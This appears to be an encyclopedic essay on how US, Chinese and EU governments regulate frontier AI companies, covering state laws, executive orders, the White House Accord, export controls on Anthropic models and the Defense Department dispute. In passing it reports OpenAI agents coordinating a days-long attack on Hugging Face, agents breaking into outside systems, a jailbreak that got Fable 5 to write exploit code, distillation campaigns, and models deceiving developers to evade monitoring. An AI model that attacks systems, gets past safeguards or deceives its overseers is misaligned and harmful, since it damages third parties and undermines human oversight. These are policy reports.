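# Government influence over AI companies and the competition between national AI industries

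## The competing AI industries and the argument about regulation

Governments influence artificial intelligence (AI) companies by passing laws, testing models, signing agreements, awarding contracts, issuing orders and opening investigations. They also want their own country's AI industry to do well against foreign ones. Regulation can conflict with this aim, because a rule that makes a company more careful may also slow it down, and a slower company may lose ground to a foreign rival. People disagree about whether domestic rules weaken a country's position, above all in the United States, where the rival is nearly always China. In *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, Sheehan (2026) described competition with China as the constant refrain of those who oppose AI regulation. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank,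 does not accept the argument.

### The companies

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. In the United States, the competition at the frontier is largely among Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Google, which makes Gemini. Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI also train their own models.

China's AI industry is far less concentrated than America's. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counted dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models. Some are large technology firms such as Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Huawei. Others have more unusual origins, such as DeepSeek, which began as a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai, which came out of Tsinghua University. Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a strong model in June 2026 that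 it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. The US government can influence most of the country's frontier AI development by dealing with three companies, but no measure aimed at one or two Chinese firms would remove China from the competition.

Europe has one well-known developer of large models, Mistral in Paris. Google's main AI laboratory is based in London, but Google is an American company. The European Union matters in this argument mostly because it is a large market and makes laws.

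In December 2026 the strongest models available to the public are American. The best models that anyone can download are Chinese, and they are some months behind. Because companies release models in bursts, the gap looks smaller in the week of a Chinese release and tends to look larger a month later. When the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its index of model capability. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that this put it above the best models of OpenAI and Google and behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at 58. By 4 December it trailed the top closed American models by 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Its predecessor, Kimi K3, ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, after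 several American companies had released new models, as ABC News reported in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

### Compute, open weights and distillation

Much of the argument depends on three technical matters. One is compute, the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train and run AI models. With more compute, a company can generally train a more capable model and serve more customers at once. The United States has a large advantage in compute. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a committee of the US Congress that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Electricity is the exception, since China adds new power stations much faster. Compute is also the ingredient that governments can most easily stop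 at a border, because advanced chips have to be shipped, whereas ideas travel in papers and in people's heads. This is why export controls are important. They are rules that forbid supplying a technology to foreign countries or persons, or require a licence for it.

A trained model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Most top American developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, so that they can watch for misuse, refuse a customer or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, alter and run the model. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, as TechNode reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Customers like open-weight models because they are cheap and private. Airbnb's customer service agent, in Chan's example, relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. But users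 can also remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the model, as the UK's AI Security Institute explained in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A government that wants to stop a dangerous open-weight model therefore has to act before its release, which it cannot do when the model is foreign.

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. They can also do it to a competitor, so a leading company that sells access to its model gives rivals a way to copy some of its abilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with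 Claude. Anthropic competes with all three and campaigns for export controls, so it has an interest in the conclusion that Chinese progress depends heavily on copying. Chan took the distillation campaigns seriously but thought they explained only part of that progress, because Chinese researchers also publish real advances.

### How rules and rivalry act on each other

Regulation and international competition affect each other. When a government's rules change what its AI companies do, they also change the country's competitive position. Rival countries may then speed up, adopt a similar rule or carry on as before, and their response affects what the government is willing to do next.

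Pre-release testing, in which a government or an outside body examines a model before the public can use it, can delay a release. If a test holds back an American company's finished model for a month, the company loses a month of sales, but the country may not lose a month of its lead. The company can use the model internally during the delay, even to help build the next one, and a foreign rival that hoped to distil the model has to wait too. Testing may also add only a few days if the government's testers work alongside the developer while it runs its own safety tests.

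If the whole month does count, its weight depends on the size of the lead. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, examined DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). A month is an eighth of that lead, and the country loses it only once, because if every model waits a month, the delays do not add up. Much confusion in the debate comes from treating this fixed delay as equivalent to a rule that slows the research itself, which can keep shrinking the lead for as long as it applies. Suppose two countries are advancing at the same speed, with one eight months ahead. If the leader slows by a tenth and the follower does not, the lead is gone in a little under seven years. If the leader slows by half, it is gone in sixteen months.

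On 21 May 2026 President Trump was due to sign an order setting up voluntary government tests of powerful new AI models 90 days before their release, but he cancelled hours before the ceremony. By Sheehan's account, he told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he did not want to risk its lead. The decision reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, and from technology executives, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. The version that Trump signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days and required no licence for new models. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the law firm Skadden still advised developers to consider whether their release dates should allow for the 30 days.

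Six weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in one set of coding tests. American officials and executives had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated the release as ending that comfort. Within days, Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, described American AI policy as being at a crossroads. There is no sign that the order had anything to do with Kimi K3. The tests under the order were voluntary and weeks old, and Moonshot had almost certainly begun work on the model earlier. But a government can grow nervous simply because its rival looks closer than it did when the last rule was being considered.

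Beijing's policy follows the same cycle. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025), Singer and Sheehan found that Chinese leaders tighten their control over technology when they feel strong and loosen it when they feel behind.

### From 2017 to 2026

In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. By Singer and Sheehan's figures, Chinese start-ups' share of the world's equity investment in AI companies rose from 11 per cent in 2016 to 48 per cent in 2017. These start-ups faced few rules at first. But from 2020, many in the Communist Party believed that China had largely caught up, and regulators brought in rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

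Two American events in late 2022 ended that confidence. In October the Biden administration restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. In November OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Chinese leaders saw how far behind their own companies were. The chip controls did modest damage at first, because Chinese firms had stockpiled chips and Nvidia, the main supplier, designed new ones that stayed within the limits. The controls also provoked a response in China. By 2025 Chinese makers had about 41 per cent of the country's market for AI chips, where Nvidia had held 90 per cent or more before 2023. Chan judged that the controls had slowed Chinese AI in the short run and might speed up Chinese chipmaking in the long run.

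China issued the first rules for systems like ChatGPT. A draft in April 2023 would have required developers to guarantee that all their training data and outputs were true and accurate, which no company could have done. Scholars and companies objected, and the government, anxious to catch up in AI, issued a milder final version in July. The European Union instead adopted a single broad law, the AI Act, in 2024.

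In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower cost. Sheehan writes that American technology shares lost hundreds of billions of dollars in value, while Gul puts the loss at a trillion. After that, few people in Washington could assume the American lead was safe.

The events of 2026, however, added to the pressure to slow AI development. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had become capable enough to do harm on their own initiative. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by outside investigators, describes the best-known case, in which OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack lasting several days on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In late July, with that incident in the news, employees of the leading companies published an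 open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which has 1,171 signatories. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. ABC7 Los Angeles covered the letter in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). In September Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown outright in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that safety work could not keep up.

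### Four positions

People who have thought about the loop disagree about what a government should do in it. Their answers fall into four groups:

- Rules at home hand the lead to rivals, so a country that is ahead should burden its companies as little as possible.
- A country can regulate and still lead, because capital, talent and compute matter far more than rules do, and China itself caught up under heavy regulation.
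- A country should slow its own developers and use export controls to hold its rivals back, so that it can spend time on safety without losing its lead.
- Rivals should agree to slow down together, since none will do so alone, and the task may be easier than it looks if they are not all running the same race.

Trump's words in May express the fear behind the light-touch view, and Sheehan's essay is a reply to it. Amodei defends combining pacing with export controls, and in November developed this position into principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Amodei also wants talks with China, so the groups overlap. Leo Gao of OpenAI made the bluntest case for an agreement in a comment on the employees' letter, writing that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". Chan gave a reason to doubt that there is a single race. In his account, Chinese policymakers care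 less about building the most powerful model than about cheap models, wide use and robots.

These people disagree more about facts than about values. Amodei is as firm as Trump that the United States should stay ahead of China. One factual disagreement is over how much rules burden companies. A test that adds three days to a release is a different policy from one that adds three months. The size and source of the American lead also matter. Export controls can protect a lead based on compute, but they do much less to protect one based on methods that rivals can read about or distil.

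If one side holds back, its rivals might speed up to take advantage, or they might have worries of their own. China's minister of state security warned in September 2026 that AI threatened the country's political security and could help hackers, while other leaders were calling for faster development. The last disagreement is over whether competition weakens rules before anyone has measured their cost. Trump, for example, gave up the 90-day test before any model had gone through it.

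## Laws, tests before release and voluntary agreements

Governments have mostly left frontier developers to write their own safety policies. The rules differ on whether a company must publish its policy, whether anyone outside checks that the company follows it, and whether an official can punish the company or keep a model off the market. In the United States, the binding rules come from the states, while the federal government relies on voluntary tests and promises. The European Union has a single law that lets officials make a company withdraw a model.

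### State laws in the United States

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall only on "large frontier developers", those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it reduces that risk, how it protects the model's weights from theft and how it uses outside evaluators. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. When the company releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. About every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment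 of the models it uses internally, including unreleased ones.

SB 53 sets no safety standard and gives the state government no power to delay a release. A company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and it can weaken them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But it may not publish one policy and follow another, or mislead people about the risks. If it does, the state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue, and far less for a company the size of Google. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

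The argument for such a light law is that legislators do not yet know what to require. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in the wrong practices, but waiting may leave people unprotected. They propose letting companies design the safeguards, requiring them to disclose the evidence behind them, and giving officials the means to check it. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, likewise treats mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

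Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are at risk. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the state decided that the attack fell below the reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This is because of how the law defines an incident. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury, and other harm counts only if it comes from a catastrophic risk. The only category that requires no harm is a model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring, and this counts only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

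According to the legislative analysis, legislators narrowed some of the bill's categories to incidents that actually cause harm. That made the law easier to comply with but removed much of its value as an early warning. Officials learn more from a serious attack that injures nobody than from a safety framework, and they still have time to act on it. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom made a mistake in vetoing Wiener's earlier, broader bill, SB 1047.

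Employees are another source of information. SB 53 forbids a developer to retaliate against staff who report a catastrophic danger to the Attorney General or federal authorities, and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for such reports. But the protection against retaliation covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower statute if they report that the company is breaking the law, but SB 53 does not protect them if they report a danger that breaks no law. Legislators also dropped contractors from the bill. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised these late amendments for narrowing eligibility.

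New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, then negotiated a rewrite and signed that in March 2026, as the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains. The new text, which the New York State Assembly (2026) took up in January, copies much of SB 53 word for word, including the thresholds and the duty to publish a framework and comply with it. It has no whistleblower chapter, though the state's Attorney General runs a portal where technology workers can report dangers.

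New York's procedures are stricter than California's. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, but because New York copied California's definition of an incident, a case like the Hugging Face attack would probably fall outside its law too. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, a large developer must also have a current disclosure statement on file and pay its share of oversight costs, according to the section reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). This is a little like a licence, but the company only has to supply information and pay, not show that its model is safe. The new oversight office can add reporting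 duties by regulation, as Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) shows, so New York can close gaps without passing another law. Illinois has a similar law.

A threshold based on computing power exempts small companies, as intended, but it can miss a strong model that a developer trained with relatively little computation, for example by distillation. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

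### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act covers far more than frontier models, but one part deals with "general-purpose" models, which can do many kinds of task. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to do large-scale harm. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in this class, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer has to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of reaching the threshold. It must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

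These duties are broad, so the Commission had independent experts write a code of practice, which appeared in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Mistral signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that refuses is still bound by the Act and must find another way to persuade the Commission that it complies.

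The Commission's AI Office checks compliance and can demand documents, obtain access to a model and evaluate it. The Commission can require a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion, compared with up to $1 million per violation in California.

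The Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based, so American and Chinese developers have the same duties there. Open-weight models with systemic risk are not exempt. The Act's scope matters for the argument about competition because it burdens foreign rivals as well as domestic companies, while a rule based on where a company works would mostly burden domestic ones. This effect is limited, because the Commission can stop a Chinese company from selling access to a model in Europe but cannot recall open weights.

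The Act's duties for model developers took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers in August 2026. The EU has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, but not these duties or fines. The Commission has had this power for only four months, which is too short for a disputed case to finish. The Act's large fines therefore so far indicate what the Commission may do, and companies are mostly responding to them as a precaution.

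### Voluntary testing under the June 2026 order

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to give the federal government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of early access, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order is mainly about cybersecurity. It directs the defence and homeland security departments to strengthen cyber defence with AI, sets up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity, and provides for classified benchmarks for AI models, according to AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies.

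A model that can find unknown flaws in software is as useful to a defender as to an attacker. If a power company or a bank can use the model for a month before criminals can, it has time to find and repair flaws in its own systems. This requires developers to agree to take part and defenders to have enough engineers to make the repairs in time, but it does not require the government to have the power to refuse a release.

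The order is a much weaker check on the developers themselves. A company that declines to take part faces no penalty under the order, and one that takes part can release its model on the thirty-first day whatever the testers found. The order also covers only release, so it does not apply to a company's internal use of a model. A company may still choose to fix a fault the testers find, since few companies want to launch a product after officials have warned them about it.

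Outsiders can hardly judge how well the tests work because the benchmarks are secret. In September the administration had still not published its framework for reviewing models. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and its allies asked for its release in *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), arguing that Congress needed to see the framework while it worked on its own rules and that the public should be able to oversee the reviewers. It is reasonable to keep some of the test questions secret, since developers could train their models to pass them and attackers could learn from them, but the case for keeping the general rules of the review secret is weaker.

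Testers therefore need the power to block a release, and they also need time. They can find out within days whether a model is good at breaking into computers, but they need longer to learn how a large group of agents behaves over weeks of unsupervised work, which is closer to what went wrong at Hugging Face.

Testers also need staff. New York announced the first full-time hire for its oversight office on 21 September 2026, about three months before enforcement was due to begin (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office will have to read the risk assessments of some of the richest companies in the world. In November the Attorney General's separate enforcement unit was still hiring. Even the Commission's power to withdraw a model is useful only if the Commission can produce an evaluation that would stand up in court against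 the developer's own experts.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which the White House now lists under SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which made safety promises to the Biden White House in 2023, did not sign.

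The companies promised four layers of controls and audits, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

- Internal controls to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release, including controls to stop it from breaking into computer systems.
- An internal team to check that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
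- An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board to receive reports from all of these people and see that the company acts on them.

Banks and other large companies already control financial risk this way. People with different interests look at the same controls, which makes it harder for directors to claim later that nobody told them. The weakness is that everyone in the chain reports to the company. The four promises do not require companies to show the auditor's findings to the government or the public, and they include no penalty for a company that ignores them. Trump told reporters that the Accord was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves.

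The Accord initially had no deadlines, but the White House published some after the administration's AI task force met the six companies on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance, according to the White House text quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadlines make the Accord easier to check, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has an auditor. But having an auditor doesn't show that a company has passed an audit, and Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that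 there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

The signatories disagree with parts of the administration about what they signed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the document was only "a start", whereas Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. The document allows both readings, because it mentions that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

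### How companies kept their earlier promises

The best evidence on whether such promises work comes from the previous set, eight commitments that the Biden White House obtained from 16 companies in 2023 and 2024. These included promises to test models before release, share information about risks and protect model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) breaks the commitments down into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and assesses each company on what it had published by the end of 2024.

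The companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI came top with 83 per cent, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, came last with 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, took the top six places with at least 60 per cent each. Security of model weights was by far the weakest area, with an average of 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero.

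That result matters for international competition because a rival that steals the weights gets the whole model without paying to train it. But it is less bad than it looks, because several of the 11 companies hardly develop models of their own, so the promise made little sense for them. The other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) averaged a little over half. A careful company may also have good reason not to describe its defences in public. However, Meta and Nvidia, which have now signed the Accord, both scored zero.

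The study scored companies only on what they disclosed. Except on public reporting, they had never promised to publish proof. A low score can therefore mean that a company broke a promise or that it kept the promise without publishing proof, and the public cannot tell which. Wang and colleagues regard this as the main flaw in the 2023 commitments, because nobody set up a way to monitor them.

It is also hard to tell from a high score whether the commitments changed a company's behaviour, because the company might have done the same without them. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, already had safety teams and might have tested their models for dangerous abilities without any promise to the White House. I think the scores are good evidence that companies keep unmonitored promises unevenly, but weak evidence about how much the promises achieved.

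Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, fit the companies that sign them and allow the public to verify them. The Accord fits its signatories better than the 2023 commitments did, because it is about companies that train and deploy frontier models. It does less well on precision, because each company decides what its "minimum internal standards" contain. It brings in outside auditors, which the 2023 commitments lacked, but the public still has to rely on the company's account of what the auditors find.

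### What voluntary agreements can and cannot do

The clearest advantage of a voluntary agreement is speed. The six companies signed the Accord about two months after the Hugging Face attack became news. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and it will take effect a year and a half later. Legislators can move faster, as they did with SB 53, which went from proposal to law in under nine months according to the dates in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). But they cannot revise a law every time a new kind of model appears.

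Voluntary measures are also more flexible. Wang and colleagues note that companies can try different ways of meeting a commitment, pursue goals other than avoiding legal risk, and use the same approach in countries with different legal systems. Companies may be more willing to cooperate too, since they have more reason to show testers an embarrassing result if the testers cannot fine them for it.

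The objection to voluntary agreements is that they work best on the companies that need them least. A company can refuse to sign, or sign and do only part of what it promised, and the promise may reassure the public even if nothing changes. Competition makes this worse, because a careful company that spends a month on extra tests falls a month behind a rival that signed the same agreement and skipped them. A law with a credible penalty reduces that disadvantage, at least among the companies it covers.

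Voluntary measures have often later become law. The leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks before California required them to, and the legislature gave as one reason for SB 53, in the law's findings, that not every company's reporting was consistent or sufficient. The Accord could also become law, and part of it may become binding sooner than its signatories expect. If a company writes its new controls and audits into the framework that it publishes under SB 53, California's Attorney General can sue it for failing to follow them.

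How much the state laws change behaviour will depend on how officials use them. In November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues described California as still at the beginning of implementation, with basic choices to make about how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. They also want California to improve its ability to evaluate models and make sure it learns of serious incidents. For now, the laws' surest effect is on what companies write down and publish. Regulators, journalists and a company's own employees can then hold it to its published promises.

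## Orders, contracts and investigations aimed at single companies

Unlike California and New York, the US federal government has no general law on frontier models, and in 2026 it repeatedly dealt with one company at a time. It relied on powers that Congress had created for other purposes, such as controlling exports, buying military equipment and protecting consumers. Officials can use some of these powers within hours and without a public explanation.

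### The export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was released to the public with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to defend software. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

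Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The same day, Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

The concern came from researchers at Amazon, who had found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter, which Reuters obtained, cited the danger that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak gave access only to routine defensive work. Its *Redeploying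 Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit.

If that is right, the order withheld only what Chinese intelligence could already get in China. But Anthropic ran the test on its own product while trying to get it back on sale. Officials also had reason to worry about more than this one jailbreak. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, and it considered the model behind Fable 5's safeguards better at hacking than all but the most skilled human experts.

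The legal basis was weaker than the security argument. Commerce often sends companies private letters telling them that they need a licence for a particular export. As Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains, it has regularly used them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. For the Anthropic letter it cited a 2018 law on emerging technologies and a regulation on military intelligence users in countries of concern. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found several problems with this:

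- Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology.
- It treated using a model over the internet as an export, although its own advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had taken the opposite view of remote access to software.
- Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power.
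- The regulation concerns particular countries, but the order covered every foreign person in the world.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The government changed course before the legal questions were settled. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported.

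In return, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also refuses more coding requests that are harmless. The company also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside government testers, computing power for government research and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks. Some of this continued existing work, but the order had clearly given the government more bargaining power.

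### The request to OpenAI

No export order covered OpenAI's GPT-5.6, although several accounts treat it as a second case of the same restriction. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to give the model first to a small set of partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June. It released the model widely on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), so the request delayed the wide release by about two weeks.

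When reporters wrote that the administration had cleared the release, a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted", pointing out that Trump's order of 2 June rules out mandatory licensing, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The official was right about the law, but OpenAI received the request less than two weeks after the government had forced its main competitor to withdraw a product, and it could guess what refusing might lead to. OpenAI complied but said, in a statement quoted by DW, that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

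### The Defense Department and Anthropic

A dispute over a military contract had already damaged Anthropic's relations with the government before June. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. The fullest record of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

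On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a "supply chain risk", a label designed for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company endangers national security and the second that national security depends on it.

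Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March. A day later Emil Michael, the official whose four-page memo justified the designation, wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the contract they were still negotiating.

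The department had a serious argument that officers planning an operation need to know their tools will work, which they can't know if the supplier may object halfway through. Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, and that Anthropic had told the department to call it in real time if it needed an exception to the restrictions. Anthropic suggested that the first episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to that use. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a supplier of critical military technology should not keep control over lawful uses of it. These concerns are a good reason to buy from another supplier, but a much weaker reason to forbid an aircraft manufacturer to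 use Claude for its payroll, which Hegseth's announcement would have done.

The department had acted under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts, which reached opposite results.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled against the government on 27 August. The law at issue there concerns an "adversary" that may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it. The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that had criticised it in the press. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair hearing, though the department was free to choose another supplier.

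On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. It applied a 2018 law whose broader definition covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product. The majority held that no bad motive is necessary. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the department cannot keep using an old version indefinitely. On free speech, the judges concluded that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the dissent of Judge Karen Henderson, who thought the law was never meant to cover a supplier that openly enforces its own terms. She warned that Anthropic's successor would face the same choice between agreeing to the Secretary's demands and being declared a threat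 to national security.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and it was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) says they probably will rehear it, because the full court has overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the department can keep Claude out of its systems, including those supplied by contractors, but the ban on all other business between Anthropic and military contractors has no legal force.

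Other parts of the government kept working with the company. In April 2026, a month after the designation, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, reportedly began using an earlier Mythos model.

### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

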